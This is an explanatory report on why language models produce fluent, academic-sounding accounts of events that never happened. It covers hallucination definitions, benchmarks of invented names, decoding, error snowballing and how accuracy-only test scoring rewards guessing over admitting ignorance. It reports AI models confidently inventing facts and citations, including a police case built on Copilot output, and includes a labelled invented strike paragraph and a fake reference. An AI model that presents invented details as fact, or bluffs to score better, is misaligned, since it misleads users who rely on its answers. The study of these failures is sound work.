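# Fluency and factual grounding when language models write about events that never happened

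## What it means to write about an event that never happened

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that produces text by predicting which word is likely to come next from the words already present. These models write well about history. Given the name of a strike, a battle or a conference, a model can produce several paragraphs with dates, causes and references. It can do the same for a fictitious event, one that never happened, whether or not the person asking knows this. Such accounts interest researchers because they can be fluent without being factually grounded, whereas scholarly writing is usually both.

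The "Dock Hill miners' strike" is an invented event. Jung and Gonen (2026) made the name for *PHANTOMBENCH*, a test set of more than 60,000 invented names and terms, by joining fragments of the names of real events. They found no match for it in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. The name doesn't specify a country or decade; the paragraph below sets the strike in Britain in 1925. That paragraph is an illustration written for this report and reproduces no model output from any study. Each number in it follows an atomic claim, the smallest statement that a reader can check as true or false on its own.

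> In July 1925 the British government agreed to subsidise miners' wages (1), and the *Daily Herald* named the day of the agreement Red Friday (2). The Dock Hill miners' strike nevertheless began that October (3), after the colliery's owners withdrew the miners' house coal allowance (4). The strike lasted eleven weeks (5) and ended when the owners restored the allowance (6). Herbert Samuel was by then chairing a Royal Commission on the coal industry (7), which later rejected nationalisation of the mines (8) and recommended lower wages (9). The Trades Union Congress began its general strike on 4 May 1926 (10).

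Claims 1, 2 and 7 to 10 are true of the period. Claims 3 to 6 describe the strike, and nothing supports them.

A reader who did not know this would have trouble telling where fact gives way to invention. Eleven weeks is a credible length for a pit dispute, and the word "nevertheless" makes the strike and the subsidy seem related. These details contribute to fluency, which is how well a text reads, in its grammar, coherence and fit with the conventions of its genre, regardless of whether it is true. Fluency can be assessed without outside evidence. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023), an introduction for general readers, describes how researchers grade machine translation. They must show a judge the original or a reference translation to learn whether a translation is faithful, but they can show the translation alone to learn whether it is fluent.

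The paragraph also has an academic register, meaning the vocabulary, structure and citation habits of scholarly writing. It uses the word "stoppage", gives dates and has an even tone, but it has no footnote, which would have added an eleventh claim to check. The paragraph has little factual grounding, the degree to which a text's claims rest on evidence about the world. Six of its ten claims are grounded, but a score of 60 per cent would overstate its grounding because every claim about the strike itself is ungrounded.

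### Where a model's words come from

Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next word in an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the base model as having learned the distribution of language in its training text. That distribution covers the way historians write about strikes as well as the particular strikes they have written about. In post-training, developers refine the base model to answer questions and follow instructions, for instance by having people rate its replies and adjusting it towards the replies they prefer. They often also aim to reduce false statements.

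A trained model keeps its parameters but not the documents it was trained on. Unless someone gives it a search tool or pastes a text into the conversation, it has nothing to look up while it writes.

When a user supplies a document, the model's output can also be judged by its faithfulness to context, which means its agreement with that document, even if the document is false. Suppose a user pastes in a local-history leaflet that describes a strike at Dock Hill in October 1925 and asks for a summary. A summary containing claim 3 would be faithful to the leaflet but have no grounding in the world. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) give the reverse case in *HalluLens*, a collection of tests for language models. A document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris, which is true but unfaithful to the document.

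Hallucination is the usual name for a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Researchers disagree about which statements count. Kalai and colleagues describe hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, which means checking a statement against the world. Bang and colleagues want to check it only against what the model had access to, in its training data or in the conversation. On their view, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is out of date, but not hallucinating, when it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the same distinction, treating factuality as something that needs an outside check and hallucination as a mismatch with the evidence the model should have used.

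The disagreement over definitions matters less for fictitious events. The strike at Dock Hill is missing from the historical record and, as far as anyone can tell, from the training data, so claims 3 to 6 fail under either definition. Kalai and colleagues similarly note in a proof that if the training data contain only valid statements, a factual error cannot be grounded in them, and their result holds under both definitions.

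### Three requests, one paragraph

If a novelist asks a model to invent a miners' strike at a place called Dock Hill and write it up as a historian would, the paragraph is a good answer. Bang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the ability to invent facts is welcome in some contexts, such as fiction.

Now a student asks, "When did the Dock Hill miners' strike end, and what did the men win?" The question presupposes, or takes for granted, that there was a strike. The paragraph would be the wrong reply, even though it has the expected form. The model should instead abstain, which means declining to answer, saying that it does not know, or questioning whether the strike took place. *HalluLens* gives a corresponding example, a request for information about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist. The sample reply praises the shop's unique collections of novels.

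Finally, a user asks what the Samuel Commission recommended without mentioning Dock Hill. Claims 8 and 9 answer the question, but the response also includes claims 3 to 6. This user is arguably worse placed than the student, who at least had a name to look up before asking. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a small example of what can slip in this way, a "Parisian Tiger" that hunters wiped out in 1885. Both the animal and its extinction are made up.

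In October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham barred supporters of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. It acted on the advice of West Midlands Police, whose case cited a match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took place. A review found that Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, had produced the reference, Sky Sports reported. The chief constable had earlier said that the force did not use AI to prepare the document; he apologised in January 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post. In *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), Parliament's Home Affairs Committee also traced some of the force's key claims about disorder in Amsterdam to a Copilot query, and concluded that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence". In August 2026 the IOPC, the police watchdog for England and Wales, announced that it was investigating the conduct of five people,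 including a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The watchdog has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

How to classify the West Ham match depends on the wording of the query, which can't be inferred from the sentence in the police file. If a member of staff asked Copilot for recent trouble involving Maccabi supporters, Copilot invented the match unprompted. If they asked what had happened when Maccabi played West Ham, the question already assumed the match had taken place.

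Under the definition proposed in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a text alone does not determine whether it contains a hallucination. The paper argues that every judgement of hallucination relies on a reference world *W*, which determines what is true for the task, and a conflict policy *P*, which determines which source takes priority when sources disagree. A view function specifies how much of *W* the model can see. Together these give a truth function *T* that takes a request *x* and an atomic claim *c* and returns true, false or unknown. An output contains a hallucination if and only if it includes at least one claim *c* for which *T*(*x*, *c*) = false.

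In one published example, a model is given a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but one who studies factual questions would not.

The definition gives different results for the same Dock Hill paragraph depending on who requested it. For the novelist, the instruction determines whether the strike occurred, and claims 3 to 6 contradict nothing within the story. For the student and the person asking about the Samuel Commission, the historical record determines whether it occurred. The request *x* is an argument of the function, so a grader who receives the paragraph without the request cannot compute the answer. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination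 in Large Language Models* (2025) also concludes, less formally, that whether generated content counts as hallucination can depend on the task and the scope the user expects. Even the novelist might want an accurate background, and could then object if claim 2 had named the wrong newspaper.

A claim about an event that never happened can be false or unknown, depending on what a researcher has established about the reference world. Liu and colleagues work through a question about Freedonia, the country in a Marx Brothers film, where the model has retrieved an article stating that Freedonia is fictional and has no real capital. The reply that its capital is Freedstadt is false, but the reply that it has two million inhabitants is unknown, because no document gives a figure. The eleven weeks of claim 5 could likewise be false or unknown. If the reference world contains the fact that no such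 strike occurred, the claim is false. If it merely contains no mention of Dock Hill, the claim is unknown, and on a strict reading of the definition the model has not hallucinated.

### "No record found" and "never happened"

Jung and Gonen established only that the name has no record in their corpus. They treat a name as non-existent when it is unattested, meaning that an exact search of the corpus returns nothing. Their corpus, Dolma, contains web pages, books, academic papers and encyclopedias, and they searched for each name in four capitalization patterns. Of the 109,573 names and terms they had generated, 31,001 occurred somewhere in Dolma. Recombining pieces of real names therefore produced a string already in use more than a quarter of the time. Of the rejected items, 3,402 occurred exactly once, and many of those would have counted as non-existent if the corpus had been slightly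 smaller.

An exact search of Dolma can miss a real event. A search for "Dock Hill miners' strike" would miss a page about "the stoppage at Dock Hill". A walkout that only a local newspaper reported may be recorded in a bound volume that nobody has scanned, and Dolma's text stops in 2023. Jung and Gonen tried to estimate how often real things were missed in a sample of 2,260 names and terms. A model with access to Google Search flagged 104 of them, or 4.6 per cent, as existing. A separate check found that 156, or 6.9 per cent, occur in Dolma under some variant wording. The second figure is probably too high, since 13 of the 42 cases they inspected by hand named something else. Removing either group barely changed their results about models. Still, any single unattested name is only probably non-existent.

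How probable it is that an event never happened depends on how complete the searched records are. Liu and colleagues also give the example of a statement that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The official records list every winner, so his absence from the 2023 entry refutes the statement. Nobody keeps a comparable list of every pit stoppage in every country. Bang and colleagues checked invented species names against a taxonomic database and invented medicines against a list of about 250,000 drugs, but they had to rely on a web search for invented shops and events.

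The weaker fact is nearly enough for testing a model. Suppose an archivist discovered that a strike at Dock Hill did begin in October 1925. Claim 3 would be true, but a model that had never met any trace of the strike would still have written it without evidence, and the match would be luck. This is why the definition of hallucination includes "unsupported" as well as "false".

Testers also don't need an answer key when the names are invented. To mark a reply about when a real but obscure strike ended, they have to find the date themselves, and a wrong answer might come from a muddled source in the training data rather than from invention. Any date given for an invented strike is unsupported, so Jung and Gonen count any information about such a name as hallucination by definition. This rule makes most sense for specific details. A statement that miners took part in the Dock Hill miners' strike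 should hardly count against the model, because it follows from the name.

The rule also assumes that the name did not appear in the model's training data, but most models were not trained on Dolma. Jung and Gonen included one small model, OLMo-7B, for which this assumption can be checked because it was pretrained on the same version of Dolma. The exact phrase does not appear in that corpus in any of the four capitalisations. For the other models, the phrase's absence from Dolma's 3.4 billion documents makes its presence in their training data unlikely but does not rule it out.

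## How a model produces scholarly prose with no event behind it

Even if the phrase "Dock Hill miners' strike" never appears in a model's training text, the text contains many miners' strikes, places with Hill in their names, and historians' explanations of why the men at one pit went on strike in a particular year. The model can combine these patterns into an account of Dock Hill through a process that doesn't depend on whether the strike happened.

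### The probability of a text

Models work in tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, so a text is a sequence of tokens *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, a mathematical account of the technology, start from the chain rule of probability, which splits the probability of a whole text into a product:

*P*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *P*(*x*₁) × *P*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × *P*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)

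Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The rule holds for any distribution over texts whatever, so it contains no information about strikes or anything else. That information comes from pretraining, which sets the parameters, θ. Developers measure how far the model's predictions fall short with a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. Only one token came next at each position, and for that reason, as *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) sets out, the loss reduces to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, added up over the text:

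*L*(θ) = −Σₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁; θ)

Training loss depends only on the tokens in a document and the probabilities the model gave them, and neither shows whether the document is right. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, call the result "fluency without a truth term". Suppose a training document correctly dates Red Friday to 1925, and the model gave "1925" a probability of 0.5 at that position. The loss there is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. At a probability of 0.1, it would be 2.30. If the printer had transposed two digits and the model had given "1952" a probability of 0.5, the loss would also be 0.69.

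Training indirectly favours true statements about famous events, because much of what people write about them is correct. Serrano and colleagues use the example of a sentence giving the year Congress signed the Declaration of Independence. "1501" would complete it as fluently as "1776", but a model that predicts text well has to give 1776 a higher probability because the training text repeats that year. No year is repeated in this way for Dock Hill. Kalai and colleagues show that the pretraining objective would lead to errors even if the training data had none. Sadi and colleagues limit their remark about the missing term to pretraining, because post-training adds other objectives.

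### One year out of many

A model writes by applying the same conditional probabilities in a loop, which the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lays out token by token. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a selection rule picks one, and the program adds it to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text. Suppose the text so far is "The Dock Hill miners' strike of". The probabilities in the following table are invented for illustration, and the example treats each year as a single token.

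| Next token | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| 1984 | 0.22 |
| 1926 | 0.18 |
| 1912 | 0.11 |
| 1921 | 0.09 |
| 1925 | 0.07 |
| 1893 | 0.06 |
| All other tokens together | 0.27 |

Britain had real coal disputes in all six of these years, which is why a model might favour them. The program draws a random number and the draw falls on 1925, which had seven chances in a hundred. From then on "1925" is part of the text, with the same standing as the words the user typed. It alters what comes later. If a following sentence begins "The men came out over", the probabilities (again invented) might look like this:

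| Continuation | If the year was 1925 | If the year was 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| wages | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| pit closures | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| house coal | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| anything else | 0.40 | 0.23 |

The year and the cause fit together because the model chose the cause based on text that already included the year. By the chain rule, and ignoring the words in between, the probability of getting both 1925 and house coal is 0.07 × 0.10 = 0.007. If "eleven weeks" has a probability of 0.08, the probability of all three details is 0.00056, or about one in 1,800. The model was very unlikely to write about this particular strike, though it was likely to write about some strike, and a second run would probably produce a different one. Kalai and colleagues saw this on a small scale when they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for one co-author's birthday and got three different wrong dates.

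Few of the words in such a paragraph involve a real choice. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) plots a model's uncertainty at each step of its reply to a factual question. Uncertainty spikes early, when the model settles on Britain as the subject, and again later, when it settles on a name. The steps in between only fill in the grammar. In the account of Dock Hill, the spikes would fall on the year, the cause, the length and the outcome.

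Always taking the most probable token, a rule called greedy decoding, can reduce factual errors compared with drawing tokens at random, but it does not eliminate them. *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022) compared greedy decoding with a common form of sampling that draws from the most likely tokens making up 90 per cent of the probability. In the output of the largest model, which had 530 billion parameters, 33.3 per cent of the people, places and other named things were absent from the relevant Wikipedia article under sampling, against 20.9 per cent under greedy decoding. However, repetition rose from 0.1 to about 16 per cent on the paper's measure. These are old models, and the gain concerns topics about which there was something to know. For Dock Hill, greedy decoding would return 1984 on every run, but the answer would be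 no better supported.

### What the genre asks for

The linguist John Swales described the introduction to a research article as a series of moves, passages that each serve a purpose, such as showing that a topic matters or that earlier work has left a gap. *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026) treats his scheme as the standard account. Short histories of an event also have customary moves: the historian sketches the context, gives the causes, narrates the course of events, reviews how other historians have seen them (the historiography) and ends on their significance. These moves recur in articles about thousands of different events, so a model can learn their order and wording and apply both to a name that never appeared in its training data.

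Much scholarly wording can be reused from one event to another. "Earlier accounts treated the dispute as a prelude to 1926, while more recent work has stressed the household economy of the coalfield" would fit almost any pit strike of the 1920s. It sounds as if the writer has read those accounts, but none exist for Dock Hill. Hedges can be reused too. When a historian writes that "perhaps four hundred men" came out, the "perhaps" reflects a judgement about the sources. A model can learn that historians hedge attendance figures and claims about motive, and can put a "perhaps" in the right place with no sources to judge, which makes the sentence more scholarly but no better grounded.

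References have the most rigid form of all. Here is an invented one, journal included: Hughes, T. (1978), "House Coal and Authority: The Dock Hill Dispute of 1925", *Journal of Regional Labour Studies*, 12(3), 201–19. The publication date is later than the strike, the title has a colon in the usual place, and the page numbers ascend. A reader would see nothing wrong with the entry and would have to search for the article to discover that it doesn't exist. In *HalluHard*, a test in which models must cite sources for their claims, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) suggest that models learn the titles of papers better than their contents because websites often repeat the titles, whereas the detailed findings tend to appear only in the full text.

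Historical writing is also full of particulars. After the words "The strike began in", nearly every historian supplies a month or a year, so a well-trained model will be close to certain that a date comes next, even when its probability is spread thinly over many dates. The sentence "The strike began at some time, for reasons of some kind" would assert almost nothing false, but a model trained to continue text as people do gives it a very low probability, because hardly anyone writes history that way. The same is true of vagueness about causes, leaders, numbers of men and terms of settlement. When the event is fictitious, imitating the genre more closely therefore usually makes the text less accurate. An account of Dock Hill with a named union official, a count of strikers and two footnotes would look more like a journal article than the plain paragraph does, but it would contain more unsupported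 atomic claims.

### How one invention supports the next

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) use "snowballing" to describe an early error leading a model into further errors that it would not otherwise make. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that a model cannot reliably answer in one step, such as whether a large number is prime. More than 95 per cent of the replies began with "Yes" or "No" and gave the justification afterwards. GPT-4 stated that 10,733 is not prime because it equals 3 × 3,577, although that product is 10,731. Asked in a new conversation whether 10,733 is divisible by 3, it answered that it is not. Across three sets of 500 questions, ChatGPT rejected 67 per cent of its own false justifications when it was shown them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87 per cent.

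In those cases the model could often identify the claim as false. A model has no such knowledge about an invented strike, and an experiment by Sadi and colleagues comes closer to that situation. They put obscure factual questions to GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and ALLaM-2-7B, and kept 111 answers in which a wrong fact led to further claims. When they replaced the wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5 to 48.1 per cent. But later errors fell by about as much when they put in a different wrong fact instead, and when they asked the questions afresh, the models got only 2 of the 111 right. The first error affected what followed, but on these questions it was not preventing the models from giving a right answer they would otherwise have given.

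The original wrong fact may have supported a chain of elaboration that any replacement would break, or the model may have made some of the later errors independently and happened to make fewer the second time. The invented probabilities for Dock Hill are consistent with both explanations. House coal is five times as likely after 1925 as after 1984, so the cause depends partly on the year, but the model would have supplied some cause whatever the year. The evidence also comes mostly from one model, since ALLaM-2-7B, the smallest of the three, produced 72 of the 111 answers.

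The same team tested how strongly models follow the text in front of them. They planted a false statement among true ones, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and then asked the models for the fact. Most language models combine information from different parts of a text by a mechanism called attention. In the longer texts, every attention-based model with at least 410 million parameters repeated the falsehood at least 94.6 per cent of the time, and most did so even on facts they had answered correctly without the text. Models of a different design, called Mamba, kept their original answer far more often. The results are partly due to the prompts, which included worked examples asking for answers from the text alone. The test also covered only models with up to about three billion parameters. Still, a model could plausibly come to rely in the same way on a year it has just written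 itself.

In longer answers from more recent models, errors cluster. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked successive claims in answers from Qwen3 models of several sizes. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the model with eight billion parameters, the ratio was 1.71. Hard topics alone could cause such clustering, so Chakrabarti reduced the problem by using only answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims.

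The paper opens by claiming that bigger models are less reliable, which its figures don't fully support. On one benchmark, 11 per cent of the 32-billion-parameter model's claims were unsupported at the start of an answer. That rate rose by 153 per cent over the answer, which works out to about 28 per cent by the end. The smallest model's rate rose from 63 per cent to about 72 per cent. The larger model got worse faster but was still much more accurate at the end.

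Chakrabarti found that a model's uncertainty about its next token jumps at the first unsupported claim, then halves within one token. A stronger model's disagreement with the text takes three to five tokens to halve. So once the model has written "1925", it can continue the sentence about house coal as easily as one about a real strike, and the sentence's rhythm may not show where the invention began.

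Inventions can also persist from one reply to the next. Fan and colleagues held three-turn conversations with models that included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and between 3 and 20 per cent of the incorrect references in the first reply reappeared later.

Whether reasoning before answering stops the build-up depends on the task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more mistakes in a long task when their earlier mistakes remain in view, and that asking them to check themselves does not fully fix this. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises the same line of work as showing that the effect disappears in a thinking mode, where the model reasons before replying. That work used dictionary lookups and running sums. A model can redo a sum, but it cannot recover the date of a strike that did not occur by reasoning. In the experiment by Sadi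 and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B also showed the dependence on the first error, even though it reasons before it answers.

### Unicorns, bears and electromagnons

One of a few well-known demonstrations that introduced the public to this kind of writing was a sample about unicorns, which OpenAI published when it announced GPT-2 in February 2019. OpenAI wrote a two-sentence prompt in which scientists found a herd of English-speaking unicorns in a remote valley in the Andes. GPT-2 continued the story in the style of a science reporter, with quotations from an invented evolutionary biologist, Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. It also gave each unicorn four horns. OpenAI noted that the sample had taken ten tries.

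Meta's Galactica, released in November 2022, was built for scientific work. Its developers trained it on papers, textbooks and reference works, and marked the citations so that the model would learn to predict them. Users soon got it to write encyclopedia entries on absurd subjects, such as the history of bears in space, and Meta withdrew the public demo after three days.

The next month, Teresa Kubacka, a data scientist trained in physics, asked the newly released ChatGPT about the "cycloidal inverted electromagnon", a phenomenon she had made up. The reply was so specific, and its citations so convincing, that she checked whether the phenomenon existed after all. The citations attributed nonexistent papers to real physicists.

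GPT-2 was a base model. Current chat products use post-trained models, which often reason before they answer, and the products can search the web. Jung and Gonen noticed that searching often helps ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini abstain on invented names, probably because the search finds nothing. Even without search, the models that Fan and colleagues tested abstained more often on wholly fabricated artworks and papers than on obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that an obscure painting leaves enough trace in the training data to prompt a guess, while a fabricated one leaves none.

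The older behaviour persists, particularly in small models working without a search. Jung and Gonen asked Gemma 3 12B, released in 2025, for the location of the "Delta Air train crash", another event they had invented. The model placed the crash in North Tarrytown, New York, and said it was also known as the "North Tarrytown train disaster", a name that matches the location it gave.

### Where the imitation falls short

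The regular moves that make the academic register easy to learn can also reveal that a model wrote a text, whether or not the text is true. *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* examines 608 introductions that four models wrote for existing research papers, half of them with Swales's moves spelled out in the prompt. The generated introductions followed a narrower, more uniform range of sequences than the human ones. A human reader told the two apart in 90 per cent of blind judgements, relying almost entirely on structure.

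Old prose is harder still to imitate. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested whether a modern model could write as people did before the First World War. They gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date, and asked it to continue in the same style. They then used a smaller model, which they had trained to estimate when a text was published, to date the real passages and the continuations. Its estimates peaked in the early twentieth century for the real passages and in the twenty-first for GPT-4o's continuations. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.310 with one example of period prose in the prompt and 0.350 with twenty, so more examples brought no improvement.

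They also built a small model, GPT-1914, and trained it only on books from 1880 to 1914. Its divergence from the real passages was 0.006, though its continuations were less coherent than GPT-4o's. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrow set of examples, seemed to achieve both low divergence and coherence. After fine-tuning on about two thousand passages from the period, GPT-4o-mini reached a divergence of 0.002, and the automated judge could barely distinguish its dates from those of the originals.

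Expert readers could often tell a real period passage from a model's imitation. The researchers chose 250 period passages on subjects that readers now understand differently. One was an encyclopedia entry on Alsace, which then belonged to Germany, and another described sunrise on the moon in rich colours, before photographs had shown otherwise. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on questions and answers drawn from such passages, then showed expert readers four unlabelled answers to a question and asked which one came from the period. The readers picked the real passage 56 per cent of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30 per cent, GPT-4o's 10 per cent and the untuned GPT-4o-mini's 4 per cent. The fine-tuned model fooled readers fairly often, but they still found the real passage more than twice as often as they would have by guessing.

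An earlier version of the test, in which readers judged one passage at a time, worked poorly. Readers agreed with each other only moderately and often had to look things up. Among other things, they had trouble deciding how ethnocentric a writer in 1914 should sound. Readers seem to notice false period prose mainly when they can compare it with real prose from the period.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models may write better pastiche. Still, the results suggest that a model could fake a present-day historian's paragraph about Dock Hill more easily than a colliery manager's letter from October 1925. The historian's style is far more common in the training data, and the letter would have to show no knowledge of anything people learned after it was written.

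## Why training favours an invented answer over an admission of ignorance

A language model can write "I know of no Dock Hill miners' strike" as easily as it can write that the strike lasted eleven weeks. Only the first sentence has any support, yet models often write something like the second. They also invent answers to questions that have a real answer they never learned. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chat products what "PGGB" stands for, and none of them abstained. One right answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

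The paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 and revises the September 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI. The paper argues that pretraining leads a model to make false statements even if its training data contain none, and that the tests developers use to compare models then give them little reason to correct this.

### Sorting valid text from plausible errors

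Nothing in pretraining labels a statement true or false. A model nevertheless sorts statements implicitly, because it gives some a higher probability than others. To measure how well it sorts them, Kalai and colleagues define a classification problem called Is-It-Valid. Imagine an examiner who tosses a coin. On heads, the examiner draws a text from the distribution behind the training data, which the proof assumes to be free of errors. On tails, the examiner picks one of the plausible but false texts, each with equal chance. The model counts the text as valid if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and as an error otherwise. The theorem ties the model's mistakes on this test to the mistakes in its own writing:

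err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The table gives each symbol's meaning and its value in a small example created for this report. In the example, the model is asked for one person's birthday, which it never saw in training, and it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| err | Probability that the model writes an error | 364/365, or 0.9973 |
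| err_iiv | Share of wrong verdicts on the Is-It-Valid test | 0.5 |
| V | The set of valid replies | 2 replies: the right date and "I don't know" |
| E | The set of plausible errors | 364 wrong dates |
| δ | Take all the texts the model counts as valid. δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives them and the total they have in the training distribution | 0 |

Each date has a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as an error. This is wrong only for the correct date, which comes up on half the tosses. The bound is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 2/364 − 0, or 0.9945, and the true error rate is slightly above it.

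A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, and the theorem allows for it through δ. In this example, the training distribution never contains that reply, so putting all the probability on it makes δ equal to 1. The right-hand side then drops just below zero, and the bound no longer rules out any error rate.

The factor of 2 comes from the coin flip, which halves the examiner's probability of drawing any given false text to 1/(2|E|). If the model counts that text as valid, it writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as high. Valid texts that the model rates too low supply the rest of the bound. If such texts make up a tenth of the training distribution, a model with a small δ must also put about a tenth of its probability on low-rated texts. Few of these are valid when errors vastly outnumber valid replies, so most of that tenth goes to errors.

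A small δ is a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if the predicted chances of rain match how often it rains. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If a model gave too much total probability to the texts it classifies as valid, scaling those probabilities down by the same factor would lower the cross-entropy loss, so training could still improve the model. Pretraining steers away from a model that always abstains.

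### Birthdays that appear once

The bound is of little use without an estimate of err_iiv, which can be made for facts that follow no pattern. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in the set. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the chance that the next statement will be about someone new. It is roughly the share of statements whose subject has appeared exactly once, which here is 20 per cent. The model has no basis for guessing a new person's birthday, so it gets almost all of those wrong.

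Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They call the share of one-off examples the singleton rate, sr. With N training examples, and with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, 364 for birthdays. With sr at 0.20, a billion examples and δ at zero, the floor is 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0050, or about 19 per cent. With only a million examples, it would be about 8 per cent, so the round figure of "at least 20 per cent" holds for very large collections. The theorem also has a second half, which shows that a calibrated model can keep its error rate down to about sr. Capital cities hardly ever appear only once, and models rarely get them wrong. The paper also cites later experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely bear out the relationship.

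Models have been notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though few real references should be singletons, meaning facts that appear only once in the training data. An article appears on its author's web page, in a CV and in other people's footnotes. The paper suggests that a neural network is simply worse than a database at storing titles. An imaginary article, such as Hughes's on house coal at Dock Hill, therefore needs a different explanation from a wrong birthday.

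### Why Dock Hill falls outside the theorem

Unlike a question about an obscure birthday, a question about the Dock Hill strike has no correct date. The only valid replies are that the strike is not known or "I don't know". A model could in principle learn the rule behind these replies, which is to abstain when the name is unfamiliar. If it did, err_iiv would be low for these questions and the bound would require no errors. But the training data contain few examples of the rule, because historians seldom write about a strike to report that it is unknown.

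The version of the theorem with prompts also averages over them, so each question counts towards err in proportion to how often it comes up. It assumes that the training data consist of ideal dialogues whose questions come from the same distribution as the questions users later ask. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption "unrealistic" and expect more errors where it fails. If a question about Dock Hill has zero probability in that distribution, err is the same whether a model always invents a date or never does. They treat prompts unlike the training data as a separate source of error. Their example is the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which may be rare in the training data and could lead some models to a wrong answer.

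The theorem also counts a reply as one error whether it contains one falsehood or ten, so the paragraph about Dock Hill and a longer version with a named union official and two invented footnotes would each count as one error. The theorem gives a reason to expect base models to supply details they have no basis for, but only tests with invented names can measure how often a model does this for a fictitious event.

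### What a guess is worth in a test

Most people use models that have gone through post-training, which is supposed to remove such errors. Santosh Vempala, speaking for Kalai and colleagues in December 2025, said that post-training could in principle remove all of them. The second half of the argument is about why it has not.

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with probability *q* of being right then earns *q* points on average, and "I don't know" earns zero, so a guess never scores below an abstention. Even a random birthday is worth 1/365 of a point. Some human examinations avoid this by deducting marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. A guess then earns

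*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

on average, which is positive only when *q* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The preprint prints 2 here, a slip that the *Nature* version corrects.) Someone who is 80 per cent sure should answer, because 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. At 60 per cent the same sum gives −0.6, and "I don't know" is the better reply.

| Chance of being right | No penalty (*t* = 0) | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
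|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The paper examines ten widely used tests, nine of which give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a model grades replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while one that is fair but contains hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest reply about Dock Hill could therefore score lower than the invented paragraph.

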